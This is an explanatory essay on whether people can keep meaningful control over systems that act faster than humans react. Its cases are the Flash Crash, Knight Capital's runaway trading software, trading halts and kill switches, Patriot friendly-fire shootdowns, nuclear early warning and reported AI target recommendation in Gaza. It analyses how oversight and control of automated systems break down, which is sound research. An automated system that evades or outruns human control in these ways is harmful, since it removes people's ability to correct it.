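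A system can get the right results without tracking. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a program that learned to tell wolves from huskies in photographs. It did well, but only because most of the wolves were standing in snow, and it would have labelled a husky in snow as a wolf. The timed muscle stimulator has the same defect. It seems to follow the person's wishes when the light is always green, but the first red light shows that it runs on a timer.

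Neither condition requires anyone to intervene in real time. Tracking concerns how a system would behave if circumstances were different, and a system that acts within a microsecond can meet that condition as well as a slow one can. Under tracing, a person can be responsible because of something they did earlier. A drunk driver may be unable to control his car when it crashes, but he is responsible because he chose to drink when he knew he would be driving.

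Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven apply this to collision avoidance systems on airliners. Pilots normally defer to these systems in split-second emergencies, although they can override them. A pilot who failed to check the equipment before flying may be responsible for a collision he had no time to prevent. If he did everything he should have, responsibility may trace back to the designers. The ability to act in real time also doesn't guarantee control, since someone who presses a button by reflex whenever a light comes on may not know what the button does.

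Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that a system can be under meaningful human control if it follows the reasons of designers or legislators rather than those of its user. For example, a car that cannot exceed the speed limit follows the legislature's reasons, even if the driver is late for work. A system can therefore remain under human control while its user loses agency, and that control can also serve bad goals.

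Mecacci and Santoni de Sio's *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness* applies the tracking condition to cars that people and software take turns to drive. It compares this condition with a model from traffic psychology that separates planning a journey, choosing manoeuvres and handling the car, which happen on very different time scales. Software could correct the steering a hundred times a second and still follow the driver's plan to avoid the motorway, so the driver would keep control of the journey without controlling the wheel.

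### Reasons that nobody foresaw

One objection is that a fast machine can only respond to reasons somebody gave it beforehand. Suppose a car's designers program it never to cross a solid white line, and a burning lorry then blocks its lane. The passengers have good reason to cross the line, but the car may have to act before they can tell it to. Wiener had the same worry about failsafe devices.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's account answers this objection to the definition, because tracking requires the system to adjust when the relevant reasons change, not just follow a fixed list. A car that stays behind the line while the fire spreads therefore fails to track human reasons and is not under meaningful human control in that situation. Engineers still have to build a car that meets the definition.

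One way is for people to update the system whenever they find a reason it misses. This takes time, so speed matters again. If a system makes 1,000 decisions a minute and an update takes a day, it will make 1.44 million decisions before the new reason has any effect.

The other way is to build a system that can work out what people would want in a new situation. It could then respond as fast as its hardware allows, but somebody would have to establish that it responds correctly. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require systems to be "demonstrably and verifiably" responsive to human reasons, but testers can only try the situations they think of. The two philosophers accept that designers may have to settle for a reasonable threshold of reliability, which depends on the system's purpose, so somebody has to decide how many mistakes are acceptable.

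A person who understands the system well, as the tracing condition requires, could limit the damage by restricting where it may act at full speed. The car might respond by itself on a clear motorway but slow down and request instructions when it meets something unfamiliar. This would work only if the car could detect that the situation was unfamiliar while there was still time to request instructions.

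## What happened when trading became too fast to supervise?

Programs make most trading decisions on modern financial exchanges, and the exchanges time-stamp their messages to the millisecond or better. Trading is therefore the best-measured case of machines acting faster than people can supervise them.

### Why being first pays

An exchange keeps a list of offers to buy and sell, called an order book. Some traders, known as market makers, keep both kinds of offer in the book and earn the small gap between the two prices, called the spread. Programs now place most of these offers. People write the programs, set their limits and watch the results, but they don't approve each trade. *Ultrafast Extreme Events* (Henrichs, Heckens and Guhr, 2025) cites an estimate that algorithms handled 92 per cent of US stock volume in 2019.

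Fast traders can profit because related prices in different markets don't adjust at the same instant. The E-Mini, a futures contract traded in Chicago, and SPY, a fund traded around New York, both follow the S&P 500 index of large American companies. When the E-Mini rises, existing offers to sell SPY are briefly too cheap. Suppose a market maker is offering 10,000 shares at $100.00 that are now worth $100.05. The first trader to accept makes $500. The market maker tries to cancel the offer, but the exchange handles one message at a time, and if ten equally fast firms are trying to accept it, the cancellation has a one in 11 chance of arriving first.

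Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015), in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, argued that continuous trading causes an arms race in speed and that competition can't end it. Even if every firm sees the same public price at the same moment, the exchange processes one firm's message first, and that firm takes the whole profit. A firm that buys a faster connection wins until its rivals buy one too. In their data, the typical opportunity to profit from a gap between the E-Mini and SPY, two instruments that track the S&P 500, lasted 97 milliseconds in 2005 and 7 milliseconds in 2011. Firms had to be faster to take these opportunities, but the opportunities did not become rarer or less profitable. Market makers widened their spreads to cover their losses to faster firms, which raised trading costs for ordinary investors.

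The 97 milliseconds of 2005 was already less than half the time a person needs to press a button when a bull's eye appears. People were therefore too slow to approve such trades one by one, and the later reduction to 7 milliseconds took no decisions away from them.

Ordinary market data show who won a race to trade but not who lost, because they leave out failed orders. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2022), in *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"*, used London Stock Exchange messages that included the failures. The sample covered 43 trading days in autumn 2015 and contained 2.2 billion messages, according to NBER's *The Race to Exploit Stock Price Differences between Exchanges*. Each of the largest stocks had about one race a minute, and races most commonly lasted 5 to 10 microseconds (millionths of a second). Six firms accounted for more than 80 per cent of wins and losses.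 The average race was worth about half the smallest possible price change, but races made up about a fifth of trading volume, and Aquilina and colleagues estimated the total at stake in the world's stock markets at around $5 billion a year.

### Price jumps that nobody can interrupt

Johnson, Zhao and colleagues (2013) argued in *Abrupt rise of new machine ecology beyond human response time* that trading at this speed had become a different kind of activity, in which people could no longer intervene. An earlier version of the paper, *Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology* (2012), reports 18,520 cases between 2006 and 2011 in which a share price moved in one direction at least ten times in a row, and by more than 0.8 per cent in total, within 1.5 seconds.

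Johnson and colleagues compared how long these jumps lasted with human reaction times. They wrote that a chess grandmaster takes about 650 milliseconds to realise that her king is in checkmate, and that in many activities people need about a second to notice a danger and act. The sizes of the jumps that lasted longer than a second fitted a power law, a pattern common in market prices in which larger moves are rarer than smaller ones. The fit broke down once they included shorter jumps. They took this as a sign that below about a second the market enters an "all-machine phase", and they built a model in which many simple programs use the same few strategies and together move the price.

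This is weak evidence about the cause, because a change in the pattern near human reaction time could have other explanations. Braun, Fiegen and colleagues (2018), in *Impact and recovery process of mini flash crashes*, found 5,529 such jumps in S&P 500 stocks during 2007 and 2008. In about 60 per cent of them, a single order moved the best available price by at least 0.5 per cent. If few offers are waiting near the current price, one large order can use them up and trade at much worse prices. A person can send that order as easily as a program can. But their data recorded times only to the nearest second, so they could not closely follow the events within a jump.

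Henrichs and colleagues used much more precise data on 100 heavily traded US stocks. They found 526 jumps in 2014 and 1,461 in 2021, though 444 of those in 2021 were in American Airlines shares on a single day. The gap between the best buying and selling prices typically widened before a jump began, and most jumps came just after the main session opened or closed, when there are fewer offers in the book. They concluded that brief shortages of offers were probably the main cause, whether people or machines were trading. They did not rule out other causes, and they lacked the full order books needed to check.

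If they are right, slowing the programs down may do less to prevent these jumps than keeping more offers in the book. People still couldn't supervise the jumps, because nobody can notice and stop one within 1.5 seconds, even when a person's order starts it. Many jumps also do lasting harm to whoever traded at the wrong moment. Braun and colleagues found that in about a quarter of cases prices almost recovered after one trade, but in about 30 per cent they regained less than a fifth of the change over the trades that followed.

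People seem to have got used to flash crashes. *The October 2014 United States Treasury bond flash crash* (2017) estimated that about a dozen happened each day in the US stock market and noted that many market participants had stopped keeping track of them.

### Five seconds on 6 May 2010

A much larger fall on 6 May 2010 became known as the Flash Crash. The two US market regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), investigated it together. According to their *May 6, 2010 Market Event Findings*, prices were already falling when, at 2:32 p.m., an investment firm started a program to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The program aimed to sell 9 per cent of the volume traded in the previous minute, whatever the price. The firm had made a sale of that size before, partly by hand, and had taken more than five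 hours to sell the first 75,000 contracts. This time it took about 20 minutes.

Volume was a poor guide because fast traders were reselling contracts to one another. Suppose the program sells 900 contracts and other traders pass each one on ten times. This adds 9,000 to the volume, so the program sells another 810 in the next minute, although no lasting buyer has appeared. If each contract changed hands more than about 11 times, every round of sales would be larger than the one before. This is the kind of growing error that made the chemical reactor unstable.

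The program wasn't the only source of selling pressure. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reported from the official findings that the program had sold about 35,000 contracts by 2:45, while all investors selling to reduce their holdings had sold about 80,000 between them. Terrence Duffy, the head of CME Group, which runs the Chicago exchange, told the Senate that in the last part of the fall the E-Mini dropped 12.75 points, or more than 1 per cent, in about half a second (Duffy, 2010).

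At 2:45:28 this fall set off the exchange's automatic safeguard, which stopped E-Mini trading for five seconds. When trading resumed, more buyers came in and the price steadied, then rose by more than 40 points. The sell program kept running until 2:51 and sold its remaining 40,000 or so contracts as the price rose. This suggests the fall ended because buyers returned, rather than because the selling stopped.

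The timing makes the pause a likely cause of the price's recovery, although one crash can't show whether the price would have recovered without it. The pause lasted five seconds, in which a trader could have read about 20 words at an ordinary speed but couldn't have investigated anything. Programs had plenty of time to recalculate their prices, and some people could have acted on decisions they had already half made. The regulators, in a passage reproduced by the blog Misunderstood Finance (2010), wrote that a pause lets people reassess their strategies and algorithms reset their parameters. This pause was long enough mostly for the algorithms. Whoever was responsible for the sell program, however, had 13 minutes before the pause to slow it down.

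The pause covered only the futures, and individual stocks went on falling. Many firms' own safeguards stopped their trading programs when prices moved too far. This gave staff time to check their data and risks, but it also removed the firms' offers to buy just when sellers needed them. Some sell orders then matched offers of a penny a share that market makers had posted only as a formality. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60 per cent away from those of a few minutes earlier, but let trades that were 50 per cent off stand. People therefore regained some control afterwards by cancelling trades the machines had made.

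### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

Knight Capital was an American broker that handled about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares. On 1 August 2012 its software sent millions of unwanted orders over 45 minutes, and Knight lost more than $460 million. These details come from the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement in which Knight neither admitted nor denied most of the findings.

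The fault was in a program that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. Knight had stopped using one of the program's functions, Power Peg, in 2003 but left the code on its servers. Power Peg relied on a counter to stop sending orders once it had bought or sold enough shares. In 2005 Knight moved the counter elsewhere and didn't retest the old code. In July 2012 it installed new software, which reused the setting that had once switched Power Peg on. The software was meant to go on eight servers, but a technician missed one and nobody checked the installation.

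When the market opened on 1 August, orders with that setting reached the eighth server and started Power Peg, which had no working counter, so it kept trading. Another part of Knight's system had registered that the customers' orders were complete, but that information never reached the program sending the orders. Wiener's ataxic patient lacked the same kind of signal. Knight made 4 million trades, nearly 1,500 a second, from 212 customer orders.

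No one could have reviewed those trades individually, but Knight's staff didn't need to. They had three chances to stop the program that required no unusual speed:

- From 8:01 a.m., an hour and a half before the market opened, an internal system sent staff 97 e-mails that mentioned "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them.
- When the market opened, senior staff saw a large position building up in one account. That account collected trades from several sources, so they couldn't quickly tell where these came from. The monitoring screen didn't show the account's limit and was running late because of the heavy trading.
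- Engineers then looked for the fault while the program continued to trade. They removed the new software from the seven servers where it worked, which started Power Peg on those as well.

Knight's staff noticed the problem within minutes and could disconnect the system, but they didn't know what was wrong and had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a system they didn't understand. They took a long time to intervene because they were trying to diagnose the problem and were unsure what to do, so faster reflexes would have made almost no difference.

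Speed still made the delay expensive. Knight lost about $10 million a minute on average. If the program had traded at a hundredth of the rate, the same 45 minutes of confusion would have cost roughly $5 million. The SEC also wrote that the speed of automated trading can turn "an otherwise manageable error into an extreme event".

### Limits and kill switches

The SEC had adopted a remedy, the market access rule, in November 2010, almost two years before Knight's loss. The rule requires brokers to block orders that would exceed a preset limit on credit or capital, or that look like mistakes or duplicates. People can take their time setting the limits, and a computer checks each order against them before it leaves the firm.

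Knight had set a limit of $2 million on the account where the unwanted shares piled up, but it wasn't connected to anything that could stop an order. By the end, the account held about $6.65 billion in positions, counting both shares owned and shares owed. If the positions grew at a steady rate, they passed $2 million in less than a second. An automatic limit could have stopped the program at that point, before anyone had looked at a screen.

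Wiener thought failsafe devices did little against dangers nobody had recognised. A capital limit partly avoids this problem because it responds to the size of a position, so its designer doesn't have to foresee the cause. Knight had tended to address specific causes instead. In October 2011 one of its trading desks accidentally used test data in live trading and lost nearly $7.5 million. According to the SEC, Knight fixed that particular problem but didn't ask more broadly whether it could block mistaken orders.

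A kill switch cuts a program or a whole firm off from the market. Knight already had automatic shutdowns for some strategies in one trading group, but not for the program that failed. A manual switch also needs a rule for when to use it. If Knight had told its staff to disconnect whenever they couldn't explain a breached limit within two minutes, the loss might have been around $20 million.

Knight's case shows what can happen without these controls, but there is less evidence on how well they work in general, because firms seldom publicise the errors that their limits catch. The case also shows that a rule isn't enough by itself. Knight's own review had concluded that the firm complied, but the SEC fined it $12 million in the first case brought under the rule.

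### Pauses for people and delays for machines

Exchanges also use delays, and economists have proposed more of them. They differ enormously in length.

| Measure | Length | What a person could do in that time |
|---|---|---|
| Speed bump | 350 microseconds | Nothing |
| Interval between batch auctions | 10 milliseconds to 1 second | At most, press a button that they were ready to press |
| Pause in the E-Mini in 2010 | 5 seconds | Read a sentence or two |
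| Market-wide circuit breaker | 15 minutes | Read the news, consult colleagues and change or cancel orders |

A circuit breaker stops trading when prices move too far. The fall on 6 May 2010 was too small to trigger the market-wide circuit breakers, so regulators introduced pauses for individual stocks and later lowered the market-wide thresholds. US stock markets now halt for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls by 7 per cent in a day, and again at 13 per cent. A fall of 20 per cent ends trading for the day.

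These halts stopped trading four times in March 2020, as the coronavirus spread. The MWCB Working Group, which reviewed them for the exchanges and the industry, concluded that they had worked as intended and appeared to calm the market without causing harm. However, nobody could observe the same days without the halts, and the exchanges helped judge a system they run. Circuit breakers may also lead some people to sell sooner, to avoid being trapped in the market by a halt.

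How long a trading pause should last depends on what has gone wrong. FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reported that advisers to the regulators thought the five-second pause had worked well in 2010 but might be too short after major news. A program can reset itself in five seconds, but a person who has just heard that a bank has failed needs much longer to work out what its shares are worth. CME still uses pauses of a few seconds in some cases, during which traders can enter, change or cancel orders (CME Group's *Velocity Logic*). Most of the price jumps that Johnson and colleagues counted are too small to trigger either kind of halt.

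Speed bumps are meant to protect slower investors from faster machines, not to give people time to supervise trading. IEX, an American stock exchange, delays incoming orders by 350 microseconds, mostly by sending them through a 38-mile coil of optical fibre. It doesn't delay its own updates to certain waiting orders whose prices follow the wider market, so it can correct an outdated price before a fast trader takes advantage of it. Delaying everything equally would achieve little, because the fastest firm would still arrive first. The delay is about 600 times shorter than a simple human reaction, so it gives no one time to reconsider a trade.

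Its effects on the market as a whole are harder to predict, because exchanges already have different delays. *To slow, or not to slow?* (2017) examines half a second of US trading in which trades reached the common price report after delays that varied by exchange, so some trades made one after another appeared at the same moment.

Budish and colleagues proposed to end the race with frequent batch auctions. The exchange would collect sealed orders for a short interval and then match them all at a single price. Suppose one firm is 10 microseconds faster than its rivals and the exchange holds an auction every tenth of a second. The firm's lead matters only if news arrives in the last 10 microseconds before an auction, which is one ten-thousandth of the interval. If it arrives earlier, several firms see the news before the auction and have to compete by offering a better price.

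Most of the support for this idea comes from theory and estimates. Aquilina and colleagues calculated that eliminating these races would reduce the market's cost of liquidity, roughly what investors pay to trade immediately, by 17 per cent. In a letter to the CFTC, Budish and colleagues argued that batching would also make small flash crashes less likely, because market makers would offer more shares if they had less to fear from faster rivals. This prediction fits the evidence that jumps happen when offers are scarce, but it does not come from a trial.

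The proposed interval between auctions has no particular connection to the speed of human thought. The 2013 version of the paper suggested one second and the published version a tenth of a second, while slides for *A Market Design Perspective HFT Debate* mention 10 milliseconds. Any of these intervals could end a race measured in microseconds, but none would have given Knight's engineers time to find the fault in their program. With ten auctions a second, the program could have sent orders to 27,000 auctions before they stopped it.

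## How does speed affect human decisions in war and nuclear warning?

An exchange can cancel bad trades after the market closes, but nobody can undo a missile strike on the wrong aircraft. People who supervise weapons therefore have to make the right decision before a strike, and the time they have varies widely. A missile approaching a ship may leave the crew a few seconds, and a nuclear attack would leave a president several minutes. Officers choosing targets for an air raid often have as long as their commanders allow.

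### Defences that fire by themselves

Suppose an anti-ship missile flies 5 metres above the sea towards a ship whose radar is 15 metres above the water. The curve of the Earth hides the missile until its distance is about

4.12 × (√15 + √5) ≈ 25 kilometres

At 300 metres per second, a little below the speed of sound, the missile hits the ship 84 seconds later. A missile three times as fast takes 28 seconds. The ship's last defence may be the Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that is effective to about 1.5 kilometres. The slower missile covers that distance in 5 seconds and the faster one in less than 2.

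The crew of a ship with a Phalanx gun can require a person to authorise firing, or they can let the gun search, track and fire by itself. The political theorist Elke Schwarz, in *Autonomous weapons systems, Artificial Intelligence and the problem of meaningful human control*, gives the Phalanx as an example of a weapon that is very hard for an operator to control because it finishes its work within a few seconds. Someone with five seconds could press a button but could hardly check whether the radar had made a mistake. The crew's main decision is when to switch the gun to automatic, and they can think about that for hours.

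Automatic weapons can also fire at the wrong target. During the 1991 Gulf War, the Phalanx gun on the frigate USS Jarrett was in automatic mode when the battleship USS Missouri released a cloud of metal strips to confuse an incoming missile. The gun fired at the cloud, and several rounds hit the Missouri.

Aegis, the US Navy's system for coordinating a ship's radars and missiles, lets the crew choose among four modes, according to P. W. Singer's *Wired for War* (2009). In semi-automatic mode, people work with the system to decide when to shoot and at what. In "automatic special" mode, people set the priorities and the computer determines how to follow them. In automatic mode, operators see the data but the system works without them. In "casualty" mode, the system does whatever it calculates will keep the ship from being hit.

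Work (2021), a former US deputy secretary of defence, explains in *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* that automatic modes exist because a large raid would overwhelm human operators. He adds that Aegis and the Army's Patriot can both return quickly to human control, which is especially important when friendly aircraft are nearby.

Patriot, a land-based system that shoots down aircraft and missiles, needs an operator's approval to fire in semi-automatic mode, but in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), John Hawley, a psychologist who had studied the system for more than 35 years, traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, an American defence against nuclear missiles. Safeguard would have fought at the edge of space during a nuclear war, where there was little else to hit. Patriot works in lower, more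 crowded airspace, but its automatic mode gave operators few chances to influence what it did.

### The Tornado

In the early hours of 23 March 2003, local time, a Patriot crew in Kuwait shot down a Royal Air Force Tornado returning from a mission over Iraq, killing both men on board. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry.

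A Patriot crew was watching for ballistic missiles when a Tornado jet began its descent. Patriot control stations display the computers' conclusions as icons, according to MIT Technology Review. The icon for the Tornado indicated an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar, coming straight at the battery. The crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire.

| What the crew could check | What they could learn from it |
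|---|---|
| Encrypted identification signal | The battery's equipment worked, but the Tornado didn't reply, because its own equipment had a fault that its crew didn't know about |
| Unencrypted identification signal | Nothing, because the battery didn't have the codes |
| The wider picture at battalion headquarters | Little, because the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States and the crew depended on a radio relay through a neighbouring battery |
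| The aircraft's later flight path | Probably that it was not a missile, but they would have had to wait |

The inquiry listed "autonomous" operation among the causes, meaning that the battery was working without proper links to its headquarters. The crew launched the missile themselves, but nearly everything they knew about the target came from the system they were supposed to be checking.

A minute is much longer than a simple reaction takes. The inquiry concluded that if the crew had delayed firing, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed. But the US Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. They gave up useful time, like the driver who grabs the wheel two seconds into a ten-second warning. Their reluctance to wait was understandable, because they believed a missile was aimed at them.

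A slower computer would have left the Patriot crew with even less than a minute to decide. They needed the missing codes, a working link to headquarters and better software rules. Patriot's definition of an anti-radiation missile was very broad because it covered the many types available worldwide. The inquiry thought it should have reflected the known threat from Iraq. People could have made all these changes before the war, when they were not under time pressure from an apparent attack.

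### Nine missiles and 41,000 flights

Ten days after the Tornado's loss, Patriot shot down a US Navy F-18 and killed its pilot. Commanders had by then put the launchers on standby to allow a second look before anything fired. According to Hawley, radar interference produced a false ballistic missile on the screen, and an officer at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to "ready". He meant only to prepare them, but the batteries under him were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor found no ballistic missile and homed in on the F-18.

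The standby order was a hold that would have worked if everyone had understood what would end it. The officer either didn't know that the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot under pressure.

American Patriot units fired on 11 targets in the war, of which nine were enemy missiles and two were friendly aircraft. This error rate of 18 per cent was high because there were so few enemy missiles. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, according to the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US defence secretary, so Patriot shot down about one friendly aircraft for every 20,000 flights. If Iraq had fired 900 missiles and Patriot had still shot down two friendly aircraft, only about 0.2 per cent of the engagements would have been mistakes.

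The Board concluded that Patriot's largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks but was a poor match for this war. It called for more operator control, supported by new software, displays and training. An Army briefing had already advised crews to operate the system manually, according to Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003).

But operators can't provide much control unless they have been prepared for it. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), a report for the Army, found that tests had repeatedly shown that Patriot misidentified targets. Its developers didn't fully fix the problem, and operators' training didn't cover it. The general responsible for air defence training described the operators' job in an email as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic." The Army's own inquiry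 complained of "crews trained to such a limited standard" and criticised their practice in rote drills.

After the F-18's loss, the Air Force took away Patriot units' authority to fire, even in self-defence. The change protected aircraft, but ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for a battery to ask another headquarters for permission. Hawley wrote that the decision effectively took Patriot out of the fight, and that luckily no more ballistic missiles came.

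### Minutes to answer a nuclear attack

Launch on warning means firing nuclear missiles after sensors report an attack but before the enemy's warheads land. Its purpose is to save land-based missiles that the attack might destroy in their silos. Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini note in *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem* (2026) that missiles typically take less than 30 minutes from launch to impact. The table shows roughly how a US president might spend that time if the missiles came from Russia. Public descriptions differ, and a real crisis might not follow any of them.

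| Minutes after launch | What happens |
|---|---|
| About 1 | Satellites detect heat from the missiles' engines |
| 2 to 5 | Officers assess whether the warning is real |
| 5 to 10 | Officials reach the president and explain the options |
| 10 to 20 | The president decides |
| 20 to 25 | Officers send the order, and crews confirm it and launch |
| Under 30 | The first warheads arrive |

Many estimates give a president less than ten minutes to decide how to respond to a nuclear missile attack. Ronald Reagan complained in his memoirs that a president would have six. A missile from a submarine near the coast could arrive in about half the time of an intercontinental missile launched from land, which might leave no time to decide. The French theorist Paul Virilio saw shrinking warning times as evidence that politicians were losing control of decisions because of speed.

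Physics determines how long a missile takes to arrive, but governments choose to treat its arrival as the deadline for retaliating. A country that can rely on hidden submarines to survive an attack doesn't have to retaliate before the warheads land. Its leaders can wait to see whether the attack is real, although they could lose their land-based missiles and perhaps their lives by waiting.

On 26 September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported that the United States had launched one missile, and then four more. The duty officer, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, was responsible for telling his superiors what the system showed, not for deciding whether to retaliate. He told them it was a false alarm. Soviet investigators later concluded that the satellites had detected sunlight reflected from clouds.

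In interviews years later, Petrov said he had expected a real American attack to involve far more than five missiles, since a small one would invite retaliation without preventing it. He also knew the satellite system was new and didn't fully trust it. Colleagues monitoring other data saw no missiles, and ground radars, which can detect missiles only after they rise above the horizon, did not confirm the attack. Even so, he said he had been only about half sure that the alarm was false.

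Petrov compared what the computer reported with what he had learned, long before the alarm, about nuclear strategy and the system's weaknesses. The Patriot crew also faced a confident classification from one system, but their training had given them little reason to doubt it and little practice in recognising false alarms.

Petrov's judgement is an encouraging example but a poor basis for a general rule. An officer who dismissed every warning of a small attack would also dismiss a real missile launched by accident or by a rogue commander. Some specialists doubt that a different report from him would have started a war, because Soviet leaders would have wanted confirmation from radar.

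Could artificial intelligence give leaders more time? Its supporters hope that faster processing of sensor data would leave more of the 30 minutes for human decisions. Amoroso and colleagues reply that people would also have to check the result, so the gain is

time gained = time saved in processing − extra time spent checking

If a program cut two minutes from the assessment but officers needed three more to check its answer, the president would have a minute less to decide. Amoroso and colleagues give three reasons to expect long checks. Officers can't tell from a program's average accuracy whether it is right this time, it can make mistakes that people would easily avoid, and it may be hard to find out why it gave its answer. They offer no measurements, so the program could still save time overall, particularly if it only organised data that officers had to read anyway.

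A quick warning is also less useful if most warnings are false. Suppose that a real attack happens once every 1,000 years and a system raises a false alarm once every 20 years. Leaders would see 50 false alarms for every real attack, however fast the computer worked. If an independent radar wrongly confirmed only one false alarm in 1,000, confirmed false alarms would be 20 times rarer than real attacks. But leaders would have to wait several minutes for the missiles to come within the radar's range.

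### Targets faster than anyone can check them

Militaries also use programs that recommend targets but do not fire at them. A person stays in the loop and decides whether to attack. The US military's Project Maven, for example, uses software to find possible targets in images from drones and other sensors. Bloomberg reported in February 2024 that Maven had helped locate targets for American air strikes in Iraq and Syria, and that people checked its suggestions.

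The most detailed allegations concern Israel's war in Gaza after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023. Reports by +972 Magazine and Local Call, based largely on anonymous Israeli sources, described a program called Gospel that recommended buildings to bomb and one called Lavender that marked people as suspected militants. They reported that automation had raised the number of targets from 50 a year to 100 a day. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff of the Israeli military, gave the same figures in a 2023 interview about earlier fighting in Gaza.

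One anonymous source said that he spent about 20 seconds on each person Lavender marked, mainly to make sure that the target was a man. According to the reports, the military knew that Lavender was wrong in about 10 per cent of cases. The Israeli military rejected this account, saying that Lavender was a database for comparing intelligence sources, not a list of people to attack, and that analysts had to examine each target independently.

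If the account is right, the check would have caught very few errors. Someone who only confirms that a target is male can't tell a militant from a male civilian. Suppose the program marks 100 people as militants, but ten of them are male civilians. The reviewer would spend 33 minutes on the list and approve all ten.

Amoroso and colleagues call this an induced shortage of time, because commanders create the pressure and could remove it. If a thorough review takes two hours, reviewing 100 targets would take 200 hours, or one eight-hour day for 25 people. Commanders could hire more reviewers or approve fewer targets. A ship's crew has no such choice when a missile is five seconds away. Commanders also face some time pressure they didn't create, because some targets move and a commander who waits may miss them.

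According to the same reports, commanders judged their staff by how many targets they produced. Amoroso and colleagues argue that this would strengthen automation bias. More time also wouldn't remove a reviewer's incentive to approve recommendations, because a reviewer who rejects one may be blamed if the target turns out to be genuine, but can blame the program after approving a bad one.

They also conclude that the reported practices broke the legal duty to take precautions in attack, which depends on the disputed facts about how reviewers worked. Their more general argument doesn't depend on those facts. They argue that a person who has to approve every target provides little oversight without enough time, information and freedom to say no.

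### Does the side that waits lose?

The military argument for removing these pauses is based on competition. If one side waits for a person to approve each attack and the other doesn't, the faster side can fire first, change its plans sooner and keep its opponent responding to events that are already over. Each side then has a reason to remove people from its decisions, even if both would prefer to keep people involved.

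The harm a delay does depends on what the other side can do during it. Suppose two ships detect each other at the same moment, and a missile takes 90 seconds to travel between them. One ship fires at once, and the other fires after its captain has thought for 60 seconds. The second ship may still be hit, but its own missile will already be on the way. Its captain would lose the chance to reply only by waiting more than 90 seconds.

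Delays matter more when there are many targets. If 100 drones arrive over 100 seconds and an officer needs 5 seconds to approve each shot, 80 of them will get through. The officer could instead approve firing at any drone in a particular area for the next two minutes. The officer would still make a decision at the start, but would lose the chance to look at each drone.

In *When Speed Kills* (2019), an article on autonomous weapons and deterrence, the political scientist Michael Horowitz argues that leaders who expect a war at machine speed to be over quickly may feel pressure to strike first in a crisis, for fear of losing before they can respond. Each side also finds it hard to know what the other's software can do, so it may race to keep up with capabilities that its rival doesn't have. But commanders want weapons that do what they intend, so they have a reason not to give up control for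 speed.

His argument is about likely pressures, and wars between highly automated forces are too rare to test it. Patriot's history fits his point about control. The system fired quickly at the wrong aircraft and killed three allied aircrew, and the response was to withdraw the whole system from combat.

### Deciding before the battle

People who accept the need for speed often reply that humans can exercise control earlier, through a weapon's design and the rules of engagement, which tell forces when they may fire. This is close to the idea of tracking, in which a system stays under human control by responding to human reasons. American designers reportedly limited the kinds of target autonomous weapons could attack, the area they could search and how long they could search it.

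In 1979 the Navy introduced CAPTOR, a deep-water mine that released a torpedo when it heard an enemy submarine, without anyone approving the attack. But the mine ignored surface ships, there were no civilians under the sea, and friendly submarines knew where the mines were. The Air Force also tested LOCAAS, a small flying weapon that could search 62 square miles for missile launchers and destroy any it found. Defence officials never put it into service because they worried that it might attack the wrong targets, especially when searching larger areas or for longer.

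These limits work well when people can predict what the weapon will meet. In the Tornado accident, people could not or did not predict this, and the inquiry found that Patriot's classification rules and rules of engagement, both forms of control in advance, contributed to the accident. Other software has put operators in a similar position. In a study of military accidents, Ding (2024) argued that decisions by procurement officials and contractors had made the eventual users likely to fail.

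Schwarz thinks that the human role shrinks even if a person formally keeps the final decision, because the system has already selected what that person sees. The US Army's ATLAS project, for instance, aimed to help tank crews find and engage targets three times faster. Its software lists "objects of interest" for a person to choose from, so the person may never consider anything the software leaves out.

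Schwarz argues that the person making that choice is prone to automation bias, often can't tell what a computer's answer is based on, and may have too little time to find out. Training might help, but frequent software updates can leave an operator's understanding of the system out of date. She also fears that people who seldom make difficult moral decisions will become worse at making them. She doubts that anyone could keep morally meaningful control of such weapons.

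The evidence for automation bias supports part of her argument, but much of it comes from aviation and other non-military work. Nobody has shown that soldiers' moral judgement declines in the way she fears. Her objection also applies better to choosing human targets than to the Phalanx. An officer deciding whether someone is a militant has many more moral questions to consider than a sailor with five seconds to stop an incoming missile.

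### Directive 3000.09 and the UN talks

The Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It also requires realistic testing, and senior officials must review many of these weapons before development and again before use. Defensive systems that people supervise, such as those protecting a ship from a sudden missile attack, are largely exempt from that review. If a weapon can't finish its attack within the time and area its commander intended, it should stop or request further instructions.

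The directive doesn't set a minimum time for human decisions. Work points out that the 2012 version didn't require a person in or on the loop either, although some readers assumed that it did. An official can exercise judgement by setting the weapon's limits in advance. Scharre (2023), in notes on the revision, observed that the phrase about human judgement had not changed, but that the testing requirement had softened, from having to "ensure" certain results to having to "provide sufficient confidence" in them.

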